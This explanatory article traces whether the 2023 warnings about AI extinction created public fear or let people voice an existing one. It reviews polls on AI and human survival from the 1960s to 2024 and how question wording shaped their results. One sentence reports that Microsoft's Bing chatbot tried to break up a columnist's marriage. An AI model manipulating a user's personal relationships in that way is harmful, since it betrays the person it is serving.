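# Public fear of AI catastrophe before ChatGPT, and what science fiction had to do with it

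## What is in dispute about public fear of AI in 2023?

Public fear of AI catastrophe is worry that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable, lasting disaster. Researchers had argued about that danger for years, but it reached front pages and government meetings only in the first half of 2023, in the months after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared. Observers largely agree on this sequence of events, but disagree about whether the warnings of 2023 gave the public a new fear or made it respectable to voice one that people already held. Many commentators think that decades of films about murderous machines had taught audiences to fear AI long before experts warned them about it.

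### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. OpenAI (2022) presented it as a free research preview, hoping to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. According to an account that the software developer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president said that a million people had used it within five days.

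Early arguments about ChatGPT were about cheating students and similar matters. The tone changed in February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, in which it tried to break up his marriage. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who reviewed the year in Techdirt's *2023*, considers that story the turning point in the coverage.

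The pause letter followed in March. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization". The letter is dated 22 March, although Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) says that Bengio, the founder of that Quebec research institute, and hundreds of others signed it on 29 March. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people feared extinction because many signers, as Weiss-Blatt points out, did not believe that AI posed such a risk and wanted attention for other risks.

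On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems such as ChatGPT, confirmed he had left Google. Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, reported that Hinton regretted his life's work and feared its use by "bad actors". In DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), Hinton said he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". He also said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

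Four weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among the signatories. The organisers chose the word "extinction" because, as their director, Dan Hendrycks, told Heaven in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, "existential risk" can mean many things to many people, and they did not want anyone to think they meant a damaged economy. The Los Angeles Times (2023) covered the statement the same day and asked whether it was a marketing ploy. TIME's cover of 12 June read "The End of Humanity".

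### Creation, licensing and salience

According to the creation account, a new product and warnings from famous people gave the public a new fear. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* gives a short version, in which critics "rose to fame" soon after ChatGPT's release by claiming that AI would kill everyone, and open letters and television interviews carried the idea into the mainstream. Weiss-Blatt gives the most thorough version, tracing half a billion dollars from organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, to groups working on extinction risk from AI. She then follows the idea from the two open letters into opinion pages and then to politicians. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, described the psychology when she told Heaven that "ghost stories are contagious".

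This evidence shows who paid for the warnings and who printed them, but not what readers believed before and after. Writers on the subject often treat the first as evidence of the second. An essay in The Conversation, for instance, describes a sharp increase in anxiety that peaked in May 2023, but the anxiety it describes is that of executives and safety researchers.

The licensing account assumes the opposite, that people already had the fear and needed it to become socially or professionally acceptable to say so. The organisers of the May statement described their purpose in nearly these terms. In the preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduces, they wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks". They hoped to overcome that difficulty and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks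 seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. A researcher who worries privately but assumes that colleagues would laugh has reason to keep quiet until a list of respected names shows otherwise.

The preamble concerns experts and public figures, and that the general public had also stayed quiet is a further inference. The Center for AI Safety claimed in its press release that the statement affirmed "growing public sentiment", which at least implies that its staff did not think they were telling the public something new.

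Both accounts rely on elite cues, which are signals from a recognised expert or leader that people use in forming or voicing an opinion. Hinton's resignation is an example. A listener who had never considered the danger might decide it must be credible if Hinton is frightened, and the cue would then have created the concern. Another listener might have had the thought for years and now feel safe mentioning it at work. In both cases the cue is the same, and the visible result is one more person talking about AI and extinction.

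Both accounts partly fit Hinton. He said he had changed his mind about how soon dangerous machines might arrive, so part of his concern was new. He also left his employer in order to speak freely, so part of what changed in May 2023 was his freedom to voice that concern.

A third possibility is that the concern already existed and became more salient. Salience is how readily a danger comes to mind, or how high it ranks, when it competes with other dangers. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a grave danger with low salience. According to the FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016), they rank exceptionally low on Americans' list of concerns, despite the seriousness of the threat. Hendrycks similarly remarked in the press release that pandemics had not been "on the public's radar" before COVID-19. Few people in 2019 would have denied that a plague could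 kill millions, but they had little occasion to think about it.

Such a concern is a latent concern, an attitude that shapes people's answers when somebody raises the subject but that they seldom express or act on otherwise. They may keep quiet because the concern embarrasses them, in which case licensing would lead them to voice it. Or they may have other things to think about, in which case a run of headlines would prompt them to voice it without anyone's permission.

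The argument continued after 2023, and commentators often frame it in terms of the Overton window, the policy analyst Joseph Overton's 1990s concept of the range of positions that are politically safe to hold at a given time. Heaven judged in June 2023 that the window had shifted and that once-extreme views had become mainstream talking points. Three years later, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, described the claim that AI could cause extinction as having been mostly outside the window until recently. He was writing about the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose warning drew more than 100 million views within days in September 2026. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, since Heaven was writing about headlines and the attention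 of world leaders, and Lichtenberg chiefly about what American politicians would say publicly. But neither is much evidence of what people privately believe, which can be well outside the range of what politicians find it safe to say.

Lichtenberg also brings in a mechanism that makes the accounts harder to tell apart. In what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so that still more people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and it can make agreement look far wider than it is. A burst of alarm in newspapers and on social media is therefore compatible with new fear, with old fear that people are only now voicing, and with a good deal of copying. Separating these requires knowing what people would have said in private before and after the burst, and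 polls are the main source for that.

### Four ways to ask the same person

Pollsters can ask about AI catastrophe in several ways, and the answers to these different questions are easy to confuse. Ruth, an invented respondent, is a 58-year-old bookkeeper who has seen two of the Terminator films and never used a chatbot.

In 2023 a pollster asks Ruth, "How worried are you that AI could one day bring about the end of the human race?" She says that she is somewhat worried. This is a prompted question because it names the danger, and her answer is prompted concern. It may report a settled view or one that she formed just after hearing the question. Some pollsters instead read out a statement and ask whether the respondent agrees. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, warns that less educated and less informed respondents are more likely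 to agree with whatever statement they hear. This is a serious worry on a subject as unfamiliar as AI was to most people before 2022.

The pollster next reads out a list (nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic, AI, an asteroid) and asks which is the greatest threat to humanity. Ruth picks nuclear war. Her answers are consistent, since she can be somewhat worried about AI and more worried about nuclear war. Asking people to pick from a list measures how they rank the items, which depends on what else is on the list and how the pollster describes it. In a January 2002 Pew poll, 34% of respondents wanted President Bush to focus on "foreign policy" rather than domestic policy, but 52% chose "the war on terrorism" when that was the alternative to domestic policy.

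If the pollster had begun with an open question, "What is the most important problem facing the country today?", Ruth would have said the price of food and not thought of AI. Open questions come closest to measuring what people think of unprompted, and they produce much lower figures for almost any topic than questions that list options. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was among the options, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it without a list. Still, failing to mention a danger when asked an open question is weak evidence that someone is unworried about it. A question about "the country today" invites answers about prices or crime, and a danger that might arrive in thirty years hardly fits. *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) addressed the same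 problem in polling about the atomic bomb.

The last kind of poll is a tracker, which repeats one question to comparable samples over time. Suppose Ruth was also in the sample in early 2022 and answered the first question "not very worried", so her answer has since changed. Most trackers interview different people each time, so pollsters can compare only the totals, while a panel goes back to the same people. Pew's guide advises pollsters to keep the wording identical and the surrounding questions similar, because a change in either can look like a change in opinion.

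Even a perfect tracker would not show why Ruth's answer changed. She may have become afraid, or she may have heard an item about Hinton on the radio that morning. Or she may have been somewhat worried all along and felt silly saying so to a stranger in 2022. Pollsters call this last problem social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look acceptable. Pew notes that it can be stronger when an interviewer is present than when people fill in a form by themselves. Licensing, by making the worry easier to admit, could therefore raise poll figures without any change in belief.

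With that qualification, the accounts predict different poll results. If 2023 created the fear, concern among people asked directly about AI should have been low before ChatGPT and climbed steeply afterwards. If 2023 mainly made an existing fear acceptable to voice, that concern should already have been considerable and changed only a little, while many more public figures spoke up. A rise in salience should be clearest in lists and open questions, where AI competes with other worries. Polls from before 2022 did find substantial worry, so anyone who thinks 2023 created the fear has to argue that those early answers meant very little.

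### Two meanings of "priming"

Films enter the dispute through the word "priming", which writers use for two quite different things.

Cultural priming is the claim that decades of fiction prepared people to understand or believe warnings about AI. Reynolds (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in the week of the pause letter, argued that the Terminator series had helped shape public perceptions of AI gone astray for almost 40 years. The BBC's *AI threats*, published in the week of the extinction statement, quotes a British television presenter who was trying to make sense of the warning while interviewing one of the researchers behind it. "I think of the Terminator, I think of Skynet", the presenter said, referring to the AI that turns on humanity in those films. The Center for AI Safety itself used Pixar's WALL-E to explain how people might come to depend completely on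 machines.

The presenter's remark is good evidence that the films supplied a picture. It doesn't show whether they also made people believe the warnings. A sceptic could just as well have made the remark, since people also say "I think of the Terminator" when they find a warning absurd. Films might make it easier to grasp what a warning is about while also making the warning less credible.

Experimental priming works on a much smaller scale. A researcher divides a sample at random, gives one half a cue (such as a film still or a paragraph about killer robots), then asks everyone the same question. Any difference between the halves beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the cue. Pollsters sometimes prime respondents unintentionally. In December 2008, Pew found that 88% of respondents who had just answered a question about President Bush's performance were dissatisfied with the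 way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not.

Short-term priming and the long-term influence of films are easy to confuse because both involve an earlier exposure and a later answer. The word "primed" is also used more loosely, as when Lichtenberg writes in 2026 of a "primed audience", meaning people already angry about data centres. If an experiment found that a clip from The Terminator raised worry for the next ten minutes, that would not show that forty years of such films had raised it permanently. Nor would a clip with no effect rule out the films' influence, because nearly everyone in the comparison group would have known about Skynet before the experiment began.

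## What did polls find before ChatGPT?

Robert S. Lee surveyed Americans about computers in 1963 and published the results in Public Opinion Quarterly in 1970. *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, a later article in Communications of the ACM, describes a 1970 North American study, evidently Lee's, in which people regarded computers either as "beneficial tools of mankind" or as "awesome thinking machines". *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) combines the two views, reporting that people found the computer awesome but useful. In both accounts Lee found awe, which is different from fear because a person can be in awe of a machine and still be glad to use it.

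Surveys over the next two decades found more unease, though little of it resembled a fear of catastrophe. Reese and colleagues describe a 1971 national survey in which slightly more than half of respondents thought computers were dehumanising people and making them too dependent, but a larger share expected computers to improve life. Creative Computing (1976) printed a survey in which people felt unable to escape the computer's influence but did not feel particularly threatened by it. About a decade after Lee's article, Australians told researchers of their "disquiet over the control computers could exercise over their lives". This is the closest of these findings to a fear of losing control to machines, but it was reported alongside worries about unemployment and dehumanisation, and the respondents may only have meant something like a computer deciding whether they got a bank loan. When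 Reese and colleagues interviewed Texans in 1984, 52% agreed that the government would be able to use new communication technology to invade people's privacy.

In 1987, the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans about AI by name. It asked whether AI, if computer scientists managed to develop it, would do society more good than harm, more harm than good, or about equal amounts of each. The most common answer was more harm, at 39%, while 20% expected more good and 29% expected equal amounts. Monmouth University Polling Institute asked Americans the same question in 2015. The share expecting more harm was 42%, too small a change to distinguish from sampling error, but the share expecting more good had fallen to 11% and the share expecting equal amounts had risen to 43%.

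These two polls provide the longest comparison over time available, but their question doesn't mention human survival, so someone who expected AI to put clerks out of work would have given the same answer as someone who expected it to kill everyone.

### Polls on survival and control, 2014 to 2021

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". That month the polling company YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed with him, and published the results in *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead ...*. Monmouth asked a question about human survival the following spring. In March 2016 the British Science Association, a charity that promotes public interest in science, released a British poll, which Robohub reported in *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally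 positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016).

Several American polls followed. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue by the AI research group AI Impacts, lists a 2017 poll by the polling company Morning Consult. The Washington think tank Brookings ran a poll in 2018, as did two researchers at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, whose results are in Zhang and Dafoe (2019), *Artificial Intelligence*. The pollster Scott Rasmussen asked voters about AI and the human race in November 2018 and again in April 2019, the second time with the survey company HarrisX (ScottRasmussen.com, *57% of voters believe that Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) is threat to the human race*, 2019). Morning Consult polled Americans again in 2021 for the Stevens Institute of Technology, a university in New Jersey.

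In the table's question column, text in quotation marks is the pollster's own wording. The other questions follow published summaries, which may differ from what respondents heard or read.

| Date | Country | Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | US | Cambridge Reports, as quoted by Monmouth | Americans, number not stated | Effect on society if scientists "really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence" | 39% more harm than good, 20% more good than harm, 29% equal |
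| December 2014 | US | YouGov | Americans, number not stated | Whether AI could lead to the end of humanity, as Hawking had predicted | 27% "probably would", 50% "probably would not" |
| 30 March–2 April 2015 | US | Monmouth | 1,005 adults, by telephone | "How worried are you" that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | 16% very, 28% somewhat, 28% not too, 27% not at all worried |
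| Published March 2016 | UK | British Science Association, as reported by Robohub | British public, number not stated | Whether the development of AI threatens humanity's long-term survival | 36% believed that it does |
| 2017 | US | Morning Consult, as listed by AI Impacts | 2,200 people, online | Whether AI is humanity's greatest existential threat | 50% agreed, 31% disagreed |
| 2018 | US | Brookings | 1,535 people, online | "Do you think artificial intelligence represents a" threat to human beings, or no threat? | 32% threat, 24% no threat, 44% don't know or no answer |
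| 6–14 June 2018 | US | Zhang and Dafoe | 2,000 adults | Whether high-level machine intelligence would be good or bad for humanity | 12% extremely bad, possibly human extinction; 22% on balance bad; 21% on balance good; 5% extremely good |
| November 2018 | US | ScottRasmussen.com | Voters, number not stated | Whether AI is a threat to the human race | 54% at least somewhat of a threat (worked out from the April 2019 release, which reported a three-point rise) |
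| 17–18 April 2019 | US | ScottRasmussen.com with HarrisX | 1,004 registered voters | Same subject as in November 2018 | 57% at least somewhat of a threat, including 16% a very serious one; 10% not a threat at all |
| 2021 | US | Morning Consult for Stevens, as listed by AI Impacts | US adults, number not stated | Whether people were concerned about AI "becoming uncontrollable" | 67% concerned |

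The pollsters asked different questions, so the figures in the last column can't be read as a trend. All but one of the polls were American, so the figures don't represent world opinion either. AI Impacts knew of 45 high-quality American surveys about AI when it last updated its list, in January 2024, but only about ten were from before 2023. Some of those had no questions about survival or control.

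Even so, when pollsters named the danger, a sizeable minority almost always agreed it was real, and in three polls more than half did. People expressed this concern only in response to pollsters' questions, but they did so years before Hinton left Google.

### Strong worry and mild worry

Three of the polls offered graded answers. The share choosing the most alarmed answer was 16% in Monmouth's 2015 poll, 12% in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, and 16% in Rasmussen's 2019 poll. The questions differ too much for the similarity to mean much, but most people who expressed concern chose a milder answer. In Monmouth's poll, 44% were worried, including 28% who were only "somewhat" worried. In Rasmussen's, 57% saw AI as a threat, including 41% who saw it as somewhat of a threat.

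Rasmussen reported that 43% of voters do not see AI as a threat, but only 10% said it was no threat at all. The other 33% must have chosen an answer in between, so they probably saw a small threat. A writer could therefore describe the same poll as showing that a majority feared AI, that only about one voter in six feared it seriously, or that nine in ten saw at least some danger in it.

The 27% who told YouGov that AI would probably end the human race may leave out many people who took Hawking's warning seriously. Hawking had said that AI "could" do so, but YouGov's answer options were that it probably would or probably would not. A respondent who saw a one-in-ten chance of that and thought Hawking was right to warn of it would have had to say that it probably would not. YouGov also found that 78% of Americans thought scientists would develop full artificial intelligence some day, so at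 least half of the sample expected the technology but did not predict that it would end humanity.

Monmouth's interviewers gave respondents more preparation. Since 30% of them had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", the interviewers explained it as the ability of machines to make decisions and think in ways similar to humans. They then asked about jobs, quality of life and five possible uses of AI, including armed drones that would decide which buildings to attack, before asking about the human race. Thinking about such drones may have made respondents readier to say they were worried, but Monmouth did not ask a second group the same question without first mentioning drones, so the size of any effect is unknown.

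Morning Consult's 2017 result looks the most dramatic, with half of respondents agreeing that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat. Only 37% said that AI was unsafe, so at least 13% of the sample agreed with the first statement without also calling AI unsafe. According to Zhang and Dafoe, nearly half of Americans in that poll said they were unfamiliar with AI. Some respondents evidently agreed with a very strong statement about AI without having a firm view on the subject.

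A Brookings survey made it easier for people to say they had no opinion on whether AI threatens human beings, and 44% did so, more than chose either side. Among the rest, people who saw a threat outnumbered those who saw none by four to three. But a "threat to human beings" would include a factory robot that injures a worker. A second Brookings survey that year asked how likely robots were to take over most human activities within 30 years, and 52% thought this very or somewhat likely. Respondents could have taken that to mean robots seizing control, or just robots doing tasks such as cooking and driving.

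### AI beside other dangers

Zhang and Dafoe ran the most detailed survey of the period. They asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human can today. They found that 34% of respondents expected such machines to be harmful for humanity, including 12% who chose the worst answer, the only one that mentioned extinction. Another 26% expected them to be beneficial, and many of the rest were neutral or did not know.

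Earlier in the same survey, each respondent estimated how likely five dangers, drawn at random from a list of 15, were to strike within ten years and how bad each would be. Respondents rated harmful consequences of AI among the less likely and less severe dangers. Natural disasters, cyber attacks and extreme weather ranked near the top for likelihood, and weapons of mass destruction ranked first for severity.

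Zhang and Dafoe suggest two explanations. The average American may not regard AI as a substantial global risk, or people may worry about advanced AI but expect the harm to be more than ten years away. The second explanation seems to conflict with another of their findings, that the median respondent gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may expect the disaster to come some years after the machines do. That is possible and would fit the 12%, but they did not ask respondents when they expected the harm.

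The ranking of the dangers is more trustworthy than the probabilities. Zhang and Dafoe calculate that if respondents thought only high-level machine intelligence could cause a global AI disaster, their estimates imply an 80% chance of disaster once such machines exist. Respondents probably did not mean this. Taken literally, their answers also imply that about eight of the 15 dangers would strike within a decade, each harming at least a tenth of humanity. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that many people just picked something near the middle of the scale, where the option was 40 to 60%.

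Zhang and Dafoe also asked respondents about 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage. One was an accident with AI in the military or in critical infrastructure that killed at least 10% of all humans. Respondents thought this roughly 12 percentage points less likely to affect large numbers of people within ten years than breaches of privacy or AI-assisted surveillance. They also rated it as less important than AI systems that act against their users' values and might physically hurt someone. These ratings make no sense as a ranking of harm alone, since the accident would kill hundreds of millions of people. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that respondents rated events as less important when they thought them improbable.

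Most of the other polls also found more concern about everyday harms than about human survival. In 2015, 72% of Monmouth's respondents thought machines that could think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, and 44% were worried about the survival of the human race. In the British poll of 2016, 60% expected AI and robots to mean fewer jobs within ten years, and 36% saw a threat to humanity's survival. Brookings found that 49% expected AI to reduce personal privacy.

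The gap was much smaller in the 2021 Stevens poll. According to AI Impacts, 74% of respondents were concerned about privacy, 72% about irresponsible use and 71% about jobs, compared with 67% about AI becoming uncontrollable. On a separate question about likelihood, 51% thought it likely that humans won't be able to control AI. Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023), a follow-up to the poll, supports AI Impacts' attribution of these figures to Stevens, since both sources give 48% as the share who thought in 2021 that AI's positives outweighed its negatives.

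The 48% and the 67% add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents were concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable and still thought it would do more good than harm. Those views are harder to reconcile if "uncontrollable" means that machines wipe out humanity, so at least some of the 67% probably had a lesser failure in mind, such as a system that its owners cannot correct.

### How little the answers moved

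Of the polls in the table, Rasmussen's two come closest to tracking opinion over time. The rise from 54% to 57% in five months is too small to count as a change, because the margin of error in the April poll alone was 3.1 points. The local television station KREM nevertheless headlined its report *More Americans becoming afraid of artificial intelligence, poll finds*.

Over the same five months, voters' fear about jobs appears to have risen considerably, while their view of AI's danger to the human race hardly changed. *Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for November 20, 2018* reported that 41% of voters worried that AI and automation would lead to mass unemployment (Rasmussen, 2018). *Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for April 25, 2019* put the figure at 53% (Rasmussen, 2019). The November column refers to "AI and automation" and the April column to "automation and robots", so a change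 of wording may account for part of the rise.

Together with the comparison between 1987 and 2015, this suggests that expectations of serious harm from AI were fairly stable before ChatGPT. But the evidence is only two pairs of polls, one of which was about society in general. They don't show what happened between 2019 and late 2022, when none of the pollsters in the table repeated a question about human survival. Monmouth next asked its survival question in January 2023.

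### Who worried

Monmouth published the fullest breakdown of who was worried. The table below combines respondents who were very worried and somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race.

| Group in Monmouth's 2015 poll | Very or somewhat worried |
|---|---|
| High school education or less | 54% |
| Some college | 45% |
| College graduates | 28% |
| Rely on technology a great deal | 36% |
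| Rely on it somewhat | 46% |
| Rely on it not much | 51% |
| Rely on it not at all | 56% |
| Had heard a lot about recent AI developments | 44% |
| Had heard a little | 42% |
| Had heard nothing | 47% |
| Aged 18–34 | 42% |
| Aged 35–54 | 43% |
| Aged 55 and over | 49% |
| Men | 42% |
| Women | 45% |

Education made the largest difference. People who had not gone beyond high school were nearly twice as likely to be worried as college graduates, and three times as likely to be very worried (22% against 7%). The more people relied on technology, the less they worried. These two patterns may be largely the same, since 54% of graduates relied on technology a great deal, compared with 26% of those with a high school education or less. Monmouth published each breakdown separately, so its figures cannot show whether reliance on technology mattered among people with the same schooling.

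Zhang and Dafoe found a similar divide in 2018, when 57% of college graduates supported the development of AI but only 29% of people with a high school education or less did. They suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate have more reason to dislike the technology. That may explain support for AI, but it explains the answers to Monmouth's survival question less well. When Monmouth asked about jobs and the economy, 75% of the least educated group and 65% of graduates expected machines that could think to do harm. That ten-point gap was smaller than the 26-point gap on human survival. If job insecurity were behind the worry about survival, the jobs question should have divided the groups at least as sharply.

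Perhaps graduates knew more about how limited AI was in 2015. They had heard more about it, but people who had heard more were not clearly more or less worried that AI might threaten the human race. This is odd because their answers to nearly everything else Monmouth asked differed considerably from those of people who had heard less. Among people who had heard nothing about recent developments, 51% expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 33% of those who had heard a lot. The share who expected it to harm jobs was 78% in the first group and 55% in the second.

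Those who had heard a lot were also unusually divided. Of this group, 19% were very worried and 35% were not worried at all, compared with 19% and 27% of those who had heard nothing. Only about 120 people, 12% of the sample, had heard a lot, so the 8-point gap could be due to chance.

In early 2015, people who followed AI news were no more afraid of AI than people who did not, and 47% of those who had heard nothing about recent developments were worried. This bears on the dispute over 2023 because it is evidence against the view that the public learned to fear AI from news coverage. But coverage could still have raised fears in May 2023, when famous AI researchers were talking about extinction.

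Age is a much less reliable guide. In YouGov's 2014 poll, 38% of people under 30 accepted that AI would probably end the human race, compared with 17% of those over 65. Four months later, Monmouth found older people slightly more worried, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Rasmussen found in 2019 that voters under 50 were a bit more concerned than older voters, while Zhang and Dafoe found older Americans much more likely to call the problems of managing AI "very important". Results were also mixed in earlier surveys about computers. Young people felt more threatened in the one that Creative Computing printed, but older Texans were more pessimistic in 1984.

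YouGov and Monmouth may have gotten different results partly because YouGov asked what people expected to happen, while Monmouth asked how they felt about it. A young person can expect robots to take over some day without fearing it, and an older person can doubt it will happen but still dislike the idea. No pollster put both questions to the same people, so this is a guess. But it suggests that YouGov's figure of four in ten young Americans is weak evidence that young people are especially afraid of AI.

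Men and women also differed less on AI's threat to human survival than on AI in general. In Monmouth's poll, 20% of women and 12% of men were very worried about that threat, but the shares with any worry were close. In Morning Consult's 2017 poll, 44% of women and 30% of men called AI unsafe. Rasmussen found Republicans only slightly more concerned than Democrats and independents.

### What experts said about the worried public

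When several of these polls came out, experts said there was little to fear. Monmouth's press release quoted Richard Scherl, a computer scientist at the university, who told worried readers there was "still a huge gap between what machines can do and human-level intelligence". When the British Science Association published its 36% figure, a network of British robotics researchers replied that the issues needed examining but that there was nothing to worry about. Michael Szollosy, the Sheffield Robotics researcher who wrote the Robohub article, thought the survey pointed to a problem with people's perceptions.

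In 2019, KREM asked Kirk Besmer, a philosophy professor at Gonzaga University, about Rasmussen's result. He called the threat "very minimal" and the stories of how such an AI would emerge "fantastical and almost magical". His colleague Paul De Palma, a computer scientist, was more worried, but about a few monopolies and billionaires controlling the technology.

Hawking was not the only exception. Zhang and Dafoe worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where researchers had studied the risk of human extinction for years. They thought the public rated the danger from AI lower than some experts on catastrophic risk did, and they recommended efforts to educate people about it, while other academics in the same few years thought the public was already too frightened.

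Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether a famous name could change minds. They showed some respondents a short article warning that an AI arms race between the United States and China could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. Reading it did not change respondents' views on military spending on AI or on cooperation with China. People can become more afraid without changing their minds about either policy, but the result gives some reason to doubt that one alarming quotation from a famous scientist was enough to move public opinion in 2018.

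A handful of press comments cannot represent what all experts thought, and reporters choose whom to quote. Still, someone who told a pollster in 2015 or 2019 that they were worried about the human race, and then read the coverage, could easily have concluded that people who knew about computers found the worry a little silly. According to the licensing account, this is when people keep a worry to themselves. The pollsters did not ask respondents whether they had ever mentioned theirs to anyone.

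## Were those people really worried?

Before ChatGPT, the share of people who appeared to fear AI catastrophe ranged from under 10% to over half, depending on the poll. In 2019, 57% of American voters told Rasmussen that AI was at least somewhat of a threat to the human race. When YouGov asked Britons in 2016 and 2022 to pick the most likely causes of human extinction from a list, fewer than 10% picked AI each time. Much of the gap comes from the polls asking different questions, though countries also differ and opinions change.

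The best evidence for this is from April 2023, when two pollsters asked Americans about AI and extinction within about two weeks of each other. Opinion had little time to change between the polls, so comparing them can show how a question's format affects the answers. Both polls came after ChatGPT, so they can't show how worried people were in 2015. YouGov interviewed 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. Later that month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, surveyed 2,444 adults online and weighted their answers to match the US population.

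| Question to Americans, April 2023 | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI will end the human race, no time limit | YouGov | 46% at least somewhat concerned, including 18% very concerned |
| Likelihood that AI will end the human race, no time limit | YouGov | 44% at least somewhat likely, including 17% very likely |
| Likelihood of extinction from AI within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% at least moderately likely |
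| Likelihood of extinction from AI within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Worry in daily life about AI's negative effects | Rethink Priorities | 72% little or none, 21% a fair amount, less than 10% a lot or more |
| Single most likely cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% chose AI |

The highest figure is more than eleven times the lowest.

### What changes the figure

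Naming a danger makes people more likely to say it concerns them. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then named nuclear weapons, 66% were. This makes little sense, since anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity has reason to fear that humanity will end. YouGov calls it an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. When YouGov named AI, 46% were concerned, about as many as when it asked about human extinction from any cause.

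In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults, without giving them a list, to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons, and 37% for pandemics. When YouGov offered Britons a list in 2023 and let them pick up to three causes, 17% picked AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, had also asked an open question, and about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI.

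Listing a cause doesn't always raise the share of people who choose it. Only 38% picked climate change from YouGov's list, while 58% named it unprompted in Rethink Priorities' survey. Rethink Priorities points out that nearly all of its respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two each. That should have lowered YouGov's figure for AI too, but it was almost twice as high as Rethink Priorities' figure. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or that they may think of it but fear looking silly if they write it down. The second explanation is a very small-scale version of the licensing account, in which seeing AI on the pollster's list makes people feel allowed to choose it. The first seems more likely, because Rethink Priorities' respondents typed their answers online with no interviewer present.

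Agree-or-disagree questions raise the figure further, because some people say yes to almost anything. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes experiments by Hill and Roberts, published in 2023, in which respondents got one of two opposite versions of the same yes-or-no question at random. Someone who believed a rumour would have to answer yes to one version and no to the other. The tendency to say yes inflated estimates of how many people believed conspiracy theories and false claims.

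Something similar probably happened in 2017, when half of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. Six years later, when Rethink Priorities gave people a list of threats, only 4% put AI first. Many people in 2017 probably agreed with an alarming sentence without comparing AI with anything else, since fear of AI is unlikely to have collapsed by the spring of 2023, when the pause letter appeared.

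Dupont (2023), writing for the British research firm Public First, reports an equally large gap. In polls that August and September, 48% of Britons agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, and 12% disagreed. But when respondents chose three issues that politicians should do more about, only 4% chose regulating new technologies such as AI, while 50% chose hospital waiting lists. Dupont thinks the second question sets too high a bar, since respondents chose other abstract issues, such as speeding up scientific progress, about as rarely. He has a point, because people can want a government to deal with an issue without putting it in their top three.

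YouGov's 46% also includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned, and without them it falls to 18%. In the same poll, 25% were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, which suggests that people don't need to be very worried to choose that answer. A few of them may have been seriously worried about aliens, but most probably meant that the idea was not completely ridiculous.

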